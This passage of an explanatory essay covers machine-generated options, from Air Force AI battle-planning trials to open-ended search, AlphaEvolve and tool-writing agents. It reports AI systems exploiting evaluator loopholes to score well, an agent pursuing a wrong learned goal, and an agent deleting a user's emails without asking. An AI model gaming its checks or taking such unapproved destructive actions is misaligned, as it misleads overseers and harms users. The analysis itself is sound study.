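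Overload can start with very few options. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes an experiment with 1.6 million customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Customers who had asked about a product without buying it received a message showing one to four products, and they were most likely to click and buy when it showed two. But a shopper can buy nothing, and that may be a good decision. A town has to get its energy from somewhere, so for a planner the quality of the choice matters more than whether people make one.

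The usual reply to the objection is that people don't need to read the whole list. A program can rank the plans, as in Bochum. Lombardi and colleagues also describe filters, such as sliders and decision trees, and tools that combine existing plans on request into one closer to what a person wants. A resident of Longyearbyen who used the sliders saw only one of the 56,050 designs at a time.

Each of these tools also influences the result. Bochum's ranking cut 691 plans to 69 for each stakeholder, still about twice as many options as the average large selection in the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed. The researchers therefore summarized the top plans as a range for each technology. The ranges are much easier to read, but the ranking formula has already determined which plans they include. Sliders let people decide more for themselves, but the order in which people move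 the sliders can affect the result. A resident of the town with the ridge who first sets solar power to 20 GWh has already committed to eight turbines, and may not notice the ridge until later.

People can correct for some of this by starting again from a different slider or changing the weights in a ranking. A town planning for 2045 has time to do either, but a military commander choosing among AI-written plans may not.

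## Air Force planning: machine-made courses of action for human commanders

Air battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. They may have only minutes to plan a strike, whereas a town has years to choose an energy plan. They also draw up courses of action, which are sequences of steps that would achieve the commander's goal. For a bombing raid, a course of action has to cover the bomber's route, weapons, and refueling, along with support from jammers and surveillance aircraft, all timed to fit together.

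In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas to see whether software could do some of this work. It called them DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, developers had about two weeks to build tools, which military personnel then used in simulated fights. DASH 1, in April, covered identifying possible actions against a target; DASH 2, in July, matching weapons to targets; and DASH 3, in September, producing complete courses of action. Six companies and a team of military programmers built the tools for DASH 2 and again for DASH 3.

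The early results were mostly about speed. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* gives the official figures for DASH 1, in which staff with AI tools made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions. The staff had already worked through a similar scenario without AI, so practice may explain some of the gain.

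### Thirty times as many options

In DASH 2, the software gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons for each target, often with reasons for the ranking. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the choices included Navy destroyers, Army missile defenses, space systems and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft.

*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) gives official results showing that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The software's accuracy was "on par with human performance".

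Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he recalls that the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

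The two accounts are compatible. If people and software make errors at the same rate, software that produces 30 times as many options also produces 30 times as many bad ones. The human error rate in DASH 2 may also have been high. The Air Force did not publish it, but about half of the human plans failed in DASH 3.

About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the group behind the experiments, said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. So at least two-thirds of that tool's errors had the same cause. Programmers can therefore remove most of the errors at once, but a commander who rejects the first plan on the list may well find the same fault in the second. If 30% of plans are bad, the top three are all bad only 2.7% of the time when their errors are independent, but 30% of the time when all the plans for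 a problem share the same errors.

### How much the 97% figure shows

The software looked much better in DASH 3. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". American, Canadian and British personnel typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

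This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores, and the optimizer's curse may have inflated the best score. But luck can't explain a gap this large unless the Air Force scored very few plans. If the human figure came from just 25 independent plans, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 66%, still far below 97%. The best tool almost certainly did better than these people on these problems.

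The human planners were at a disadvantage, however. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explains that the organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put the participants under time pressure. Most participants had trained for Air Force air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data.

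People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well each missile or jammer works. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had reorganized all the tables and translated the text into a form its software could use. The result is therefore good evidence that software can plan well once somebody has organized the relevant facts. In a real war those facts would change by the hour, and somebody would have to keep them organized.

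*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) defines a valid plan as, essentially, one that could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. A valid plan could therefore use twice as many aircraft as necessary or be easy for the enemy to predict. The Air Force evaluated the plans, but its announcement does not identify the judges or describe how they scored a plan. It is therefore unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from software, and knowing this could have influenced close calls.

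The 97% also does not show that developers had fixed the kind of error General Claude described, because a tool could do well in this test and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so human operators announced effects such as airfield closures and delays.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. This suggests that a more useful test would compare the final plans people approve with and without the software, and count the remaining errors.

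### Experiments and deployments in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force linked the three functions in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. Linking tools can compound their errors. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

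In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. Some of that improvement may come from the team's extra week of practice. Airmen and Space Force personnel also gave immediate feedback on the software's reasoning to developers sitting behind them. This process is useful for improving the software but doesn't reliably measure how well it will work for people who did not help build it.

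Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). A later DASH experiment added software that measured each trial as it ran, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for the validity of the plans. The main public figures on accuracy are still from 2025.

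In June 2026, the Pentagon also launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and presents options to commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system does not select or strike targets autonomously. A defense intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury against Iran. NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational in August, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy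 and AI, Part I* (2026).

A plan can also look valid but rest on a false premise. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Somebody had used AI to help produce the report. The claim was false, but the military had already begun planning a response. Checking fuel, weapons and timing would not have caught the error, which was in the reason for acting.

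### What it takes to check 6,000 plans

Suppose a tool produces 6,000 plans for 20 problems in one hour, and 70% are valid. That leaves 1,800 invalid plans, and even at 90% validity there would be 600. This is only an illustration, since the 70% figure came from one company and may not apply to either of the tools that produced 6,000 solutions. If a person needs one minute per plan, reading all 6,000 takes 100 hours.

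A commander doesn't need all 6,000 plans to be good, though. Someone who goes down each ranked list and stops at the first plan that passes will read an average of 1.4 plans per problem, or about 29 in total, if errors are independent. Subtle errors will still get through. If the reader catches 80% of bad plans and never rejects a good one, about 8% of the approved plans will be bad. The reader will also never see the other 5,971 plans, so generating them helps only if the ranking has brought the best ones to the top.

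A second program could check the plans first. If it catches 90% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, it will pass 3,990 good plans and 180 bad ones. But if two-thirds of the bad plans come from one omission, such as ignoring cloud, and the checking program has the same omission, it will pass all 1,200 of those and 60 of the other 600. The table shows how this affects the work left for people, assuming a plan's rank is unrelated to its validity.

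| What people read | Plans to read | Time at one minute each | Bad plans among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6,000 | 100 hours | 1,800 |
| Everything that passes an independent check | 4,170 | 70 hours | 180 |
| Everything that passes a check with the same omission | 5,250 | 88 hours | 1,260 |
| Top three per problem, no check | 60 | 1 hour | 18 |
| Top three per problem after an independent check | 60 | 1 hour | about 3 |
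| Top three per problem after a check with the same omission | 60 | 1 hour | about 14 |

Showing a shortlist saves nearly all the reading time, but only an independent check removes most of the errors. The simplest way to make a check independent is to base it on facts that the planning software lacks, such as a live weather feed.

The assumption about rank is probably too optimistic. Software that ignores cloud will overrate infrared weapons when the weather makes them useless, and may rank plans that use them higher. The top three could then contain more bad plans than a random three.

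People also have to be able to find the errors that remain. Richards and Arrington expect AI to allow smaller headquarters with more expertise per officer, but they warn that removing too many people makes a headquarters fragile. Cutting staff could also remove the specialist who would have noticed that a sensor can't see through cloud. The remaining staff may also not have enough time to check the AI's output. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

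### More options, but not always more variety

The Air Force counted options without reporting how much they differed. Suppose a strike could use five routes, four weapons, three refueling plans and five take-off times, for 300 combinations. A commander may see only five real alternatives among them, one for each route. In that case, software that lists all 300 has searched thoroughly but given the commander little more to consider than the five routes.

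Some evidence suggests that the tools make people consider new kinds of options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that if he needed to investigate something, he would automatically think of a surveillance aircraft such as the RC-135. DASH 2 made him consider a space system, which might do the job without endangering a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. People are therefore often least able to check the options that most widen their thinking.

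The DASH tools work with forces and weapons that people have already described to them. Language models can also suggest ideas that nobody has listed, but people who use the same model tend to end up with similar ideas. In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some could request story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories about 8% higher for novelty when the writer could request up to five ideas than when the writer had no AI. But the stories written with AI ideas were also roughly 10% more similar to one another.

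Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, found a stronger effect when they reanalyzed earlier experiments. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people without ChatGPT were all distinct.

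Using several models may not solve this. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver. Instructions can help somewhat. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that asking models for several answers with the probability of each made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did.

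None of these experiments involved military planning, where fuel and distance rule out many ideas that a story could use, but they do help with a disagreement about AI in headquarters. An essay from the Belfer Center at Harvard argues that AI planning agents could reduce groupthink and open up new approaches. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that shared models reduce the diversity of thought that lets people notice what the models miss. Both could be right, because a model could give each staff ideas it would not have had alone while making the plans of different staffs more alike, as with the short stories. An enemy with a similar model might then find those plans easier to predict.

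As a precaution, the staff can write down their own plan before they look at the software's list. This takes about 19 minutes at the speed of the people in DASH 3, so it suits planning before an operation better than decisions during one. Writing their own plan also keeps the staff in practice for when the software is unavailable.

### Who writes the menu

Ohlund wants computers to consider every possible combination and give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he distinguishes a human in the loop, who helps prepare the decision, from a human on the loop, who makes the final decision after the computer has made all the recommendations and put them in order.

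The second arrangement gives whoever designs the ranking a great deal of influence. Suppose the software ranks plans for disabling a radar by speed and shows only the fastest three. The first would take 20 minutes and put six aircraft at risk, the second 25 minutes and four aircraft, and the third 30 minutes and five aircraft. A commander who cares most about the crews picks the second. The same commander would have preferred the fourth plan, which would take 45 minutes and jam the radar from a safe distance with no aircraft at risk, but the software doesn't show it.

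Whoever selects the plans a commander sees can have almost complete influence over which one is chosen. Suppose there are 300 plans, the commander sees three, and whoever selects those three knows the commander's preferences. The selector can then get the commander to choose any plan except the two the commander likes least. For example, to get the plan the commander ranks 298th chosen, the selector shows it alongside the 299th and 300th. This can happen even when every description is accurate and the commander chooses freely and sensibly each time.

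A ranking formula that gives too much weight to speed will steer commanders towards fast plans, whether or not its designers meant it to. Human staffs have always been able to steer commanders too, but a commander can ask an officer what they left out. Officers also have different biases, whereas a single formula would have the same bias in every headquarters that used it. The formula also has more plans to leave out, since a staff that writes three can show the commander all of them.

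In DASH 2, the tools could rank plans by the commander's intent, which is the commander's broad guidance about the purpose of an operation. That should help, but somebody still has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one fewer aircraft at risk. Commanders could set those trade-offs before seeing any plans, as Keeney recommends for objectives in general, and the software could show how adjusting the trade-offs changes the shortlist. It could also reserve one place on the shortlist for the best plan that differs substantially from the others, such as the one that jams the radar.

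Training exercises could test the ranking. The software could sometimes replace one plan on the shortlist with a valid plan chosen at random from those it had left out, without telling the commander which plan was random. If commanders chose the random plan about as often as the others, the ranking would not reflect what they wanted.

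## Open-ended search: from robot mazes to machine-written algorithms

The Air Force's software judged each plan by how well it served a commander's goal. Open-ended search instead tries to keep producing new and varied results, without converging on one goal. It can help even someone who has a goal, because a search that always favors the options that look closest to the goal can reach a dead end.

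*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) demonstrated this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using sensors that detect nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm starts with many simple networks, makes altered copies of those that score highest, and repeats. The obvious score is how close the robot is to the goal when its time runs out. But some dead ends stop just short of the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores well. The real route initially leads away from the goal, so the algorithm discards robots that start along it. Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive when pursuing it misdirects the search like this.

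Their alternative, novelty search, leaves the goal out of the score and rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. The score for a behavior x is

[dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.

In the maze, x is the robot's final position. The k behaviors most similar to it, μ₁ to μₖ, come from the current population and from an archive of behaviors that were unusual when they first appeared. The distance between two behaviors is the square of the straight-line distance between the final positions. If k is 3, a robot whose nearest neighbors ended 10, 20 and 20 units away scores (100 + 400 + 400) / 3 = 300. A robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbors 1, 2 and 2 units away, scores 3, however close it is to the goal. The program checks whether each robot has reached the goal only so that it can stop the search.

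The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Score based on closeness to the goal | Score based on novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the goal-based score. On the hard maze, the goal-based score did no better than picking robots at random.

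Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot. A score based on distance traveled favors robots that fall forward as far as possible, and these rarely lead to robots that walk. Over 50 runs, robots covered an average of 2.9 m in 15 seconds with the distance score and 4.0 m with novelty search. The best robots covered 6.8 m and 13.7 m, respectively.

### Stepping stones, and how novelty search gets lost

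Lehman and Stanley explain these results in terms of stepping stones, the intermediate results from which a search can reach its goal. Useful stepping stones often don't resemble the goal. To escape a finger trap, a person has to push their fingers together, which seems to trap them further. A robot that swings its legs back and forth may fall sooner than one that topples forward, but the swinging could develop into walking.

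This argument shows why closeness to a goal can be a bad guide, but it doesn't show that novelty is a good one. In the maze without outer walls, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and end up somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this maze in only five runs out of 100, which is not significantly better than two.

How behavior is described matters as well as how many behaviors are possible. In the enclosed maze, novelty search still worked well when it compared 200 positions along each robot's path instead of just the last one. It did much worse when it compared robots only by their distance from the goal, solving the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. By that measure, a robot in a dead end looks the same as one on the right route at the same distance. Novelty search needs a description of behavior that separates useful differences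 from useless ones, and in these experiments the researchers supplied it.

### Keeping variety without getting lost

One remedy is to keep an archive of solutions that are both good and varied. An algorithm called MAP-Elites does this by sorting solutions into cells according to chosen features and keeping only the best solution in each cell. Suppose an archive of programs has one cell for short, fast programs, another for long, fast ones, and so on. A new program has to beat only the program already in its cell, so a long program that scores 60 can survive alongside a short one that scores 90, and later changes might raise the long program's score to 95. Because the number of cells is limited, minor variations can't fill the archive. But someone has to choose the features, and the archive preserves variety only in those features.

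A search can also reward both novelty and closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley report that when another researcher repeated the maze experiment, rewarding novelty alone produced solutions fastest, but rewarding both produced more exact ones.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge what is worth exploring. Its agents learn tasks in simulated worlds, and an ordinary program first favors tasks on which an agent's success rate is changing. This skips tasks that are far too hard or already mastered, but the agent could still spend its time learning to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI therefore describes the agent's existing skills to the language model and asks which other tasks people would find interesting. It then multiplies the chance of practicing each task judged boring by 0.001.

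In one test, a simplified version of Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, it would spend 14% of its practice on interesting tasks without the language model. With the model labeling every task correctly, this would rise to 99.4%.

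In the Minecraft test, OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and made the boring ones by changing the numbers in the interesting ones. The test therefore shows that a language model can filter out repetition. It is weaker evidence that the model can recognize a stepping stone whose value nobody has noticed yet, because the model learned what is interesting from what people had already written.

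### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a varied archive with a fixed objective. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a simple working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a program from the archive, along with several others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
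2. A language model proposes changes to the program. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ideas.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
4. Promising programs go into the archive.

The archive uses ideas from MAP-Elites and divides programs into "islands" that evolve partly separately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features that keep the archive varied.

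For many mathematical problems, the programs search for an answer instead of stating one. Each gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that one slow call to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidates using little computation. Programs that make large improvements tend to do well early on, and those that make fine adjustments do well later.

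Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. In one case, it arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that works recursively on larger matrices dates from 1969 and uses 49, though some methods that don't work recursively use fewer. Applied recursively to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new method uses about 10% fewer multiplications than the 1969 one, because (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

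Google also deployed some of the programs. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centers, which would otherwise go unused. Another program made a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped speed up the training of its own underlying models.

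### What has surpassed it, and why

Other systems soon beat some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) improved AlphaEvolve's bound for an autocorrelation inequality, which concerns a function combined with shifted copies of itself. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) improved another bound, for an uncertainty inequality from Fourier analysis, and reported a slightly better way to pack circles in a square.

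| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.50286, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3482, Gideoni and colleagues |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 2.6360, Gideoni and colleagues |

Gideoni and colleagues also tested whether elaborate search methods help. They compared simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending \$20 per method on each. Repeated sampling, which keeps the best of many independent programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Another method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve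 on six.

Novikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that AlphaEvolve did worse on two tasks when it always started from the original program. Both findings could be right, since building on earlier programs may help even if choosing carefully among them adds little. Larger budgets may also favor the elaborate systems. On the 11-dimensional sphere problem, the simple methods reached only 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve 402, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the archive.

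Gideoni and colleagues improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality by restating the problem themselves, in a form that was easier to optimize and allowed a larger class of functions. All three methods then reached 0.3482 on the same \$20 budget. Restating the problem lowered the bound by 0.0039, after AlphaEvolve's search had lowered it by 0.0002. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that such systems are open-ended only in a limited sense, because the systems don't change the most important parts of the problem.

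Even a hint can widen the search. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. It got stuck on sets much larger than the best known until the researchers told it what size was possible. With only that extra information, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known result.

### Why the evaluator must be hard to fool

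A search that examines thousands of programs is likely to find mistakes in its evaluator, and it will keep the programs that exploit them. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 points. A program can get a better score with a function that dips below zero between those points. If the function consists of a finite number of flat steps, the evaluator can check every step, which closes this loophole.

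AlphaEvolve's best-supported results come from problems where a check can be exact or where the program can do little damage. For matrix multiplication, the evaluator rounded each method's numbers to whole or half numbers so it could test whether the method was exactly right. The data-center rule only ranks machines that another program has already found suitable for the job. Google also tested the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, then measured its effect after deployment. When AlphaEvolve rewrote some low-level code, an automatic test compared the new code's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

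Other AI systems can sometimes provide the proof. For one problem about sets of points, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form a computer could check. For harder versions of the problem, AlphaProof couldn't do this, and the researchers checked the proofs by hand.

A noisy evaluator can also mislead a search, even if it has no loophole. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design sequences of language-model calls for solving competition mathematics problems, and measured each design's accuracy only three times. The winning designs did much worse on new problems, where they were less accurate than a simple majority vote among several answers. This is the optimizer's curse again, and measuring the leading designs more times reduces it.

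Writing a good evaluator can take most of the human effort. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked over many months to discover the unstated constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. More people now have to do this work, since Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's announcement (2025).

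### Creativity and control

AlphaEvolve's users try to score what they want. Designers of a more open-ended system may instead reward something quite different, hoping it will lead to what they want. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that this makes such systems hard to control. They distinguish the ideal objective, which is what the designer wants, including safety, from the explicit incentives, which are the pressures that drive the search. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also develop their own goals, called agent incentives.

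Suppose a designer wants robots that can find people in collapsed buildings. In simulation, the search rewards robots for reaching places no robot has reached before. Open doors usually lead to such places, so the robots learn to head for open doors. In a real building, the nearest open door may lead outside, and a robot that heads for it is pursuing neither the designer's aim nor the novelty that the search rewarded.

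Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution. Evolution favors survival and reproduction, but people pursue substitutes such as sweet food and sex, even when overeating harms them or birth control prevents reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues also see a benefit, since people could not have developed much of what they value, including art and justice, if they had cared only about reproducing. But people benefit because their own goals changed, whereas the designer of an AI system is in evolution's position and may not like the goals its agents develop.

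The experimental support for this argument is uneven. AlphaEvolve's cheating is direct evidence that a search can satisfy its explicit incentives without achieving the designer's aim. Researchers have also seen agents acquire the wrong goal in ordinary reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an agent learned to run to the end of each level of a video game, where it had always found a coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. That experiment had a fixed reward, so it shows that an agent's incentives can diverge from the designer's aim, but not that open-ended search makes the divergence worse.

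Evidence is mixed for the claim that nobody can foresee the outcome from the starting conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues cite cane toads, which caused great ecological damage in Australia without controlling the pests they were meant to eat. But they also cite foxes, which breeders successfully tamed within 30 generations. They consider the evidence inconclusive and suggest copying a search partway through, continuing each copy with different random choices, and measuring how far the results diverge.

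The maze experiments show on a small scale that a search's outcome can be predictable even when its path is not. On the hard maze, the time novelty search took varied widely from run to run, but 39 of 40 runs reached the goal. With two walls removed, 95 of 100 runs failed, so a search that is reliable in one environment can usually fail in a slightly different one. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether novelty search can find many new behaviors without ever trying one that crashes into a wall, much as the spinal-cord algorithms stayed within a safe set.

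### Whether unpredictability is part of the definition

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), makes a stronger claim, that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. It uses a definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which a system is open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let L(t, s) be the observer's expected error when they have seen everything up to time t and try to predict the product at a later time s. The system is novel if, for any times t < s, there is a still later time u with

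L(t, u) > L(t, s).

So someone who stops watching will always face later products that are harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for any t < s < u,

L(s, u) < L(t, u),

which means that watching for longer makes any given future product easier to predict. Television static fails this test because watching it for longer doesn't help.

A single safety test before release therefore can't cover everything the system will produce later. But unpredictable products need not be harmful. A program could invent chess puzzles forever without endangering anyone. The learnability condition gives some support to the continuous monitoring that Sheth and colleagues recommend, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. But people may not be able to watch closely enough, especially if the system produces new results faster than they can study them.

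Sheth and colleagues also argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They don't test this experimentally, and a faster, more reliable evaluator could improve both speed and safety without reducing novelty. Their main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch. A security audit of the collection found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that growth can outpace security work, but many fast-growing software projects have the same problem.

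Sheth and colleagues also cite an incident in which an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. The agent was pursuing an assigned task when its memory failed, so the incident has little bearing on searches that reward novelty. It is more relevant to agents that run for a long time or modify themselves, which the researchers regard as partway to open-endedness.

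### Whether further progress needs open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential for AI to surpass people across a wide range of tasks. If a system only pursues a fixed objective, people have to supply a new one once it meets the first. Ecoffet and colleagues add that for many years, researchers didn't know how useful deep neural networks would become, so a search that kept only the methods that performed best at the time might have dropped them.

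The maze and walking experiments support part of this case, because they show that a fixed objective can prevent a search from reaching the goal it was meant to measure progress toward. They don't show that open-endedness is necessary, because the researchers could have designed a better score by hand in both experiments. For the maze, it could have measured the remaining distance along the corridors. That requires already knowing the route, which is possible for a small maze but not for an unsolved scientific problem.

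AlphaEvolve is evidence against the need to abandon fixed objectives, since it set records while optimizing fixed scores. But people chose its problems, wrote its evaluators and often gave it hints. Gideoni and colleagues found that restating a problem helped more than improving the search, but they too restated it themselves. Their result shows how much a wider space can help, but leaves open whether a machine could find that space itself, and whether it would need to abandon a fixed objective to do so.

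## Agents that write their own tools

AlphaEvolve writes programs as answers to a problem, but a language-model agent can also write programs for its own use and keep them as new actions.

An agent that writes its own tools consists of a language model and an ordinary program that connects it to a computer. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a file reader, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model outputs text in a set format that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool, gives the model the result and prompts it for the next step. If the list is fixed, the agent can do only what some combination of those tools allows.

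### How DynaSaur adds a tool

In *DynaSaur*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024) argue that a fixed list of tools restricts what an agent can plan and do, and requires people to think of and write every tool. Their agent acts by writing Python code, so it can create a new function when no existing one fits.

Suppose an agent has to count the green cells in an Excel sheet (Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example). A tool that converts files to text loses the colors, but the agent can write a function that takes a file and a color and counts the matching cells. It runs the function on the sheet and, if the code fails, uses the error message to help correct it. The agent then stores the function with a short description. When a later task involves highlighted cells, the agent can retrieve the function and call it directly or use it inside a new one.

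Nguyen and colleagues used GAIA, a set of questions that require skills such as searching the web and reading files, to test whether an agent does better when it can write its own tools. The agent answered 35.2% correctly with fixed tools, 38.8% when it could also write functions, and 41.8% when it could store and reuse them too. On the 165 questions in GAIA's public set, these percentages correspond to 58, 64 and 69 correct answers. Each ability added only five or six correct answers, and some of that gain could be chance.

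### Adding actions through training

*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ExpA, a method in which designers choose the new actions, whereas in DynaSaur the agent invents them. Training teaches the model when these actions help. A language model normally chooses its next token (a word or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary. ExpA adds choices that are not words, such as one that switches the model to a calculator. The model can then choose only calculator buttons until it presses "=", when the result appears as text and the model returns to ordinary language.

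The designers set the starting probability of each new action to roughly that of the words describing it, so the model is about as likely to switch to the calculator as it was to write "calculate". But a model with no experience of the calculator may still use it too rarely to learn that it helps. For each practice attempt, Yue and colleagues therefore create a second version that forces the switch at a point where the model was fairly likely to write "calculate". If every ordinary attempt at the problem fails, training uses the difference

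r′ − r,

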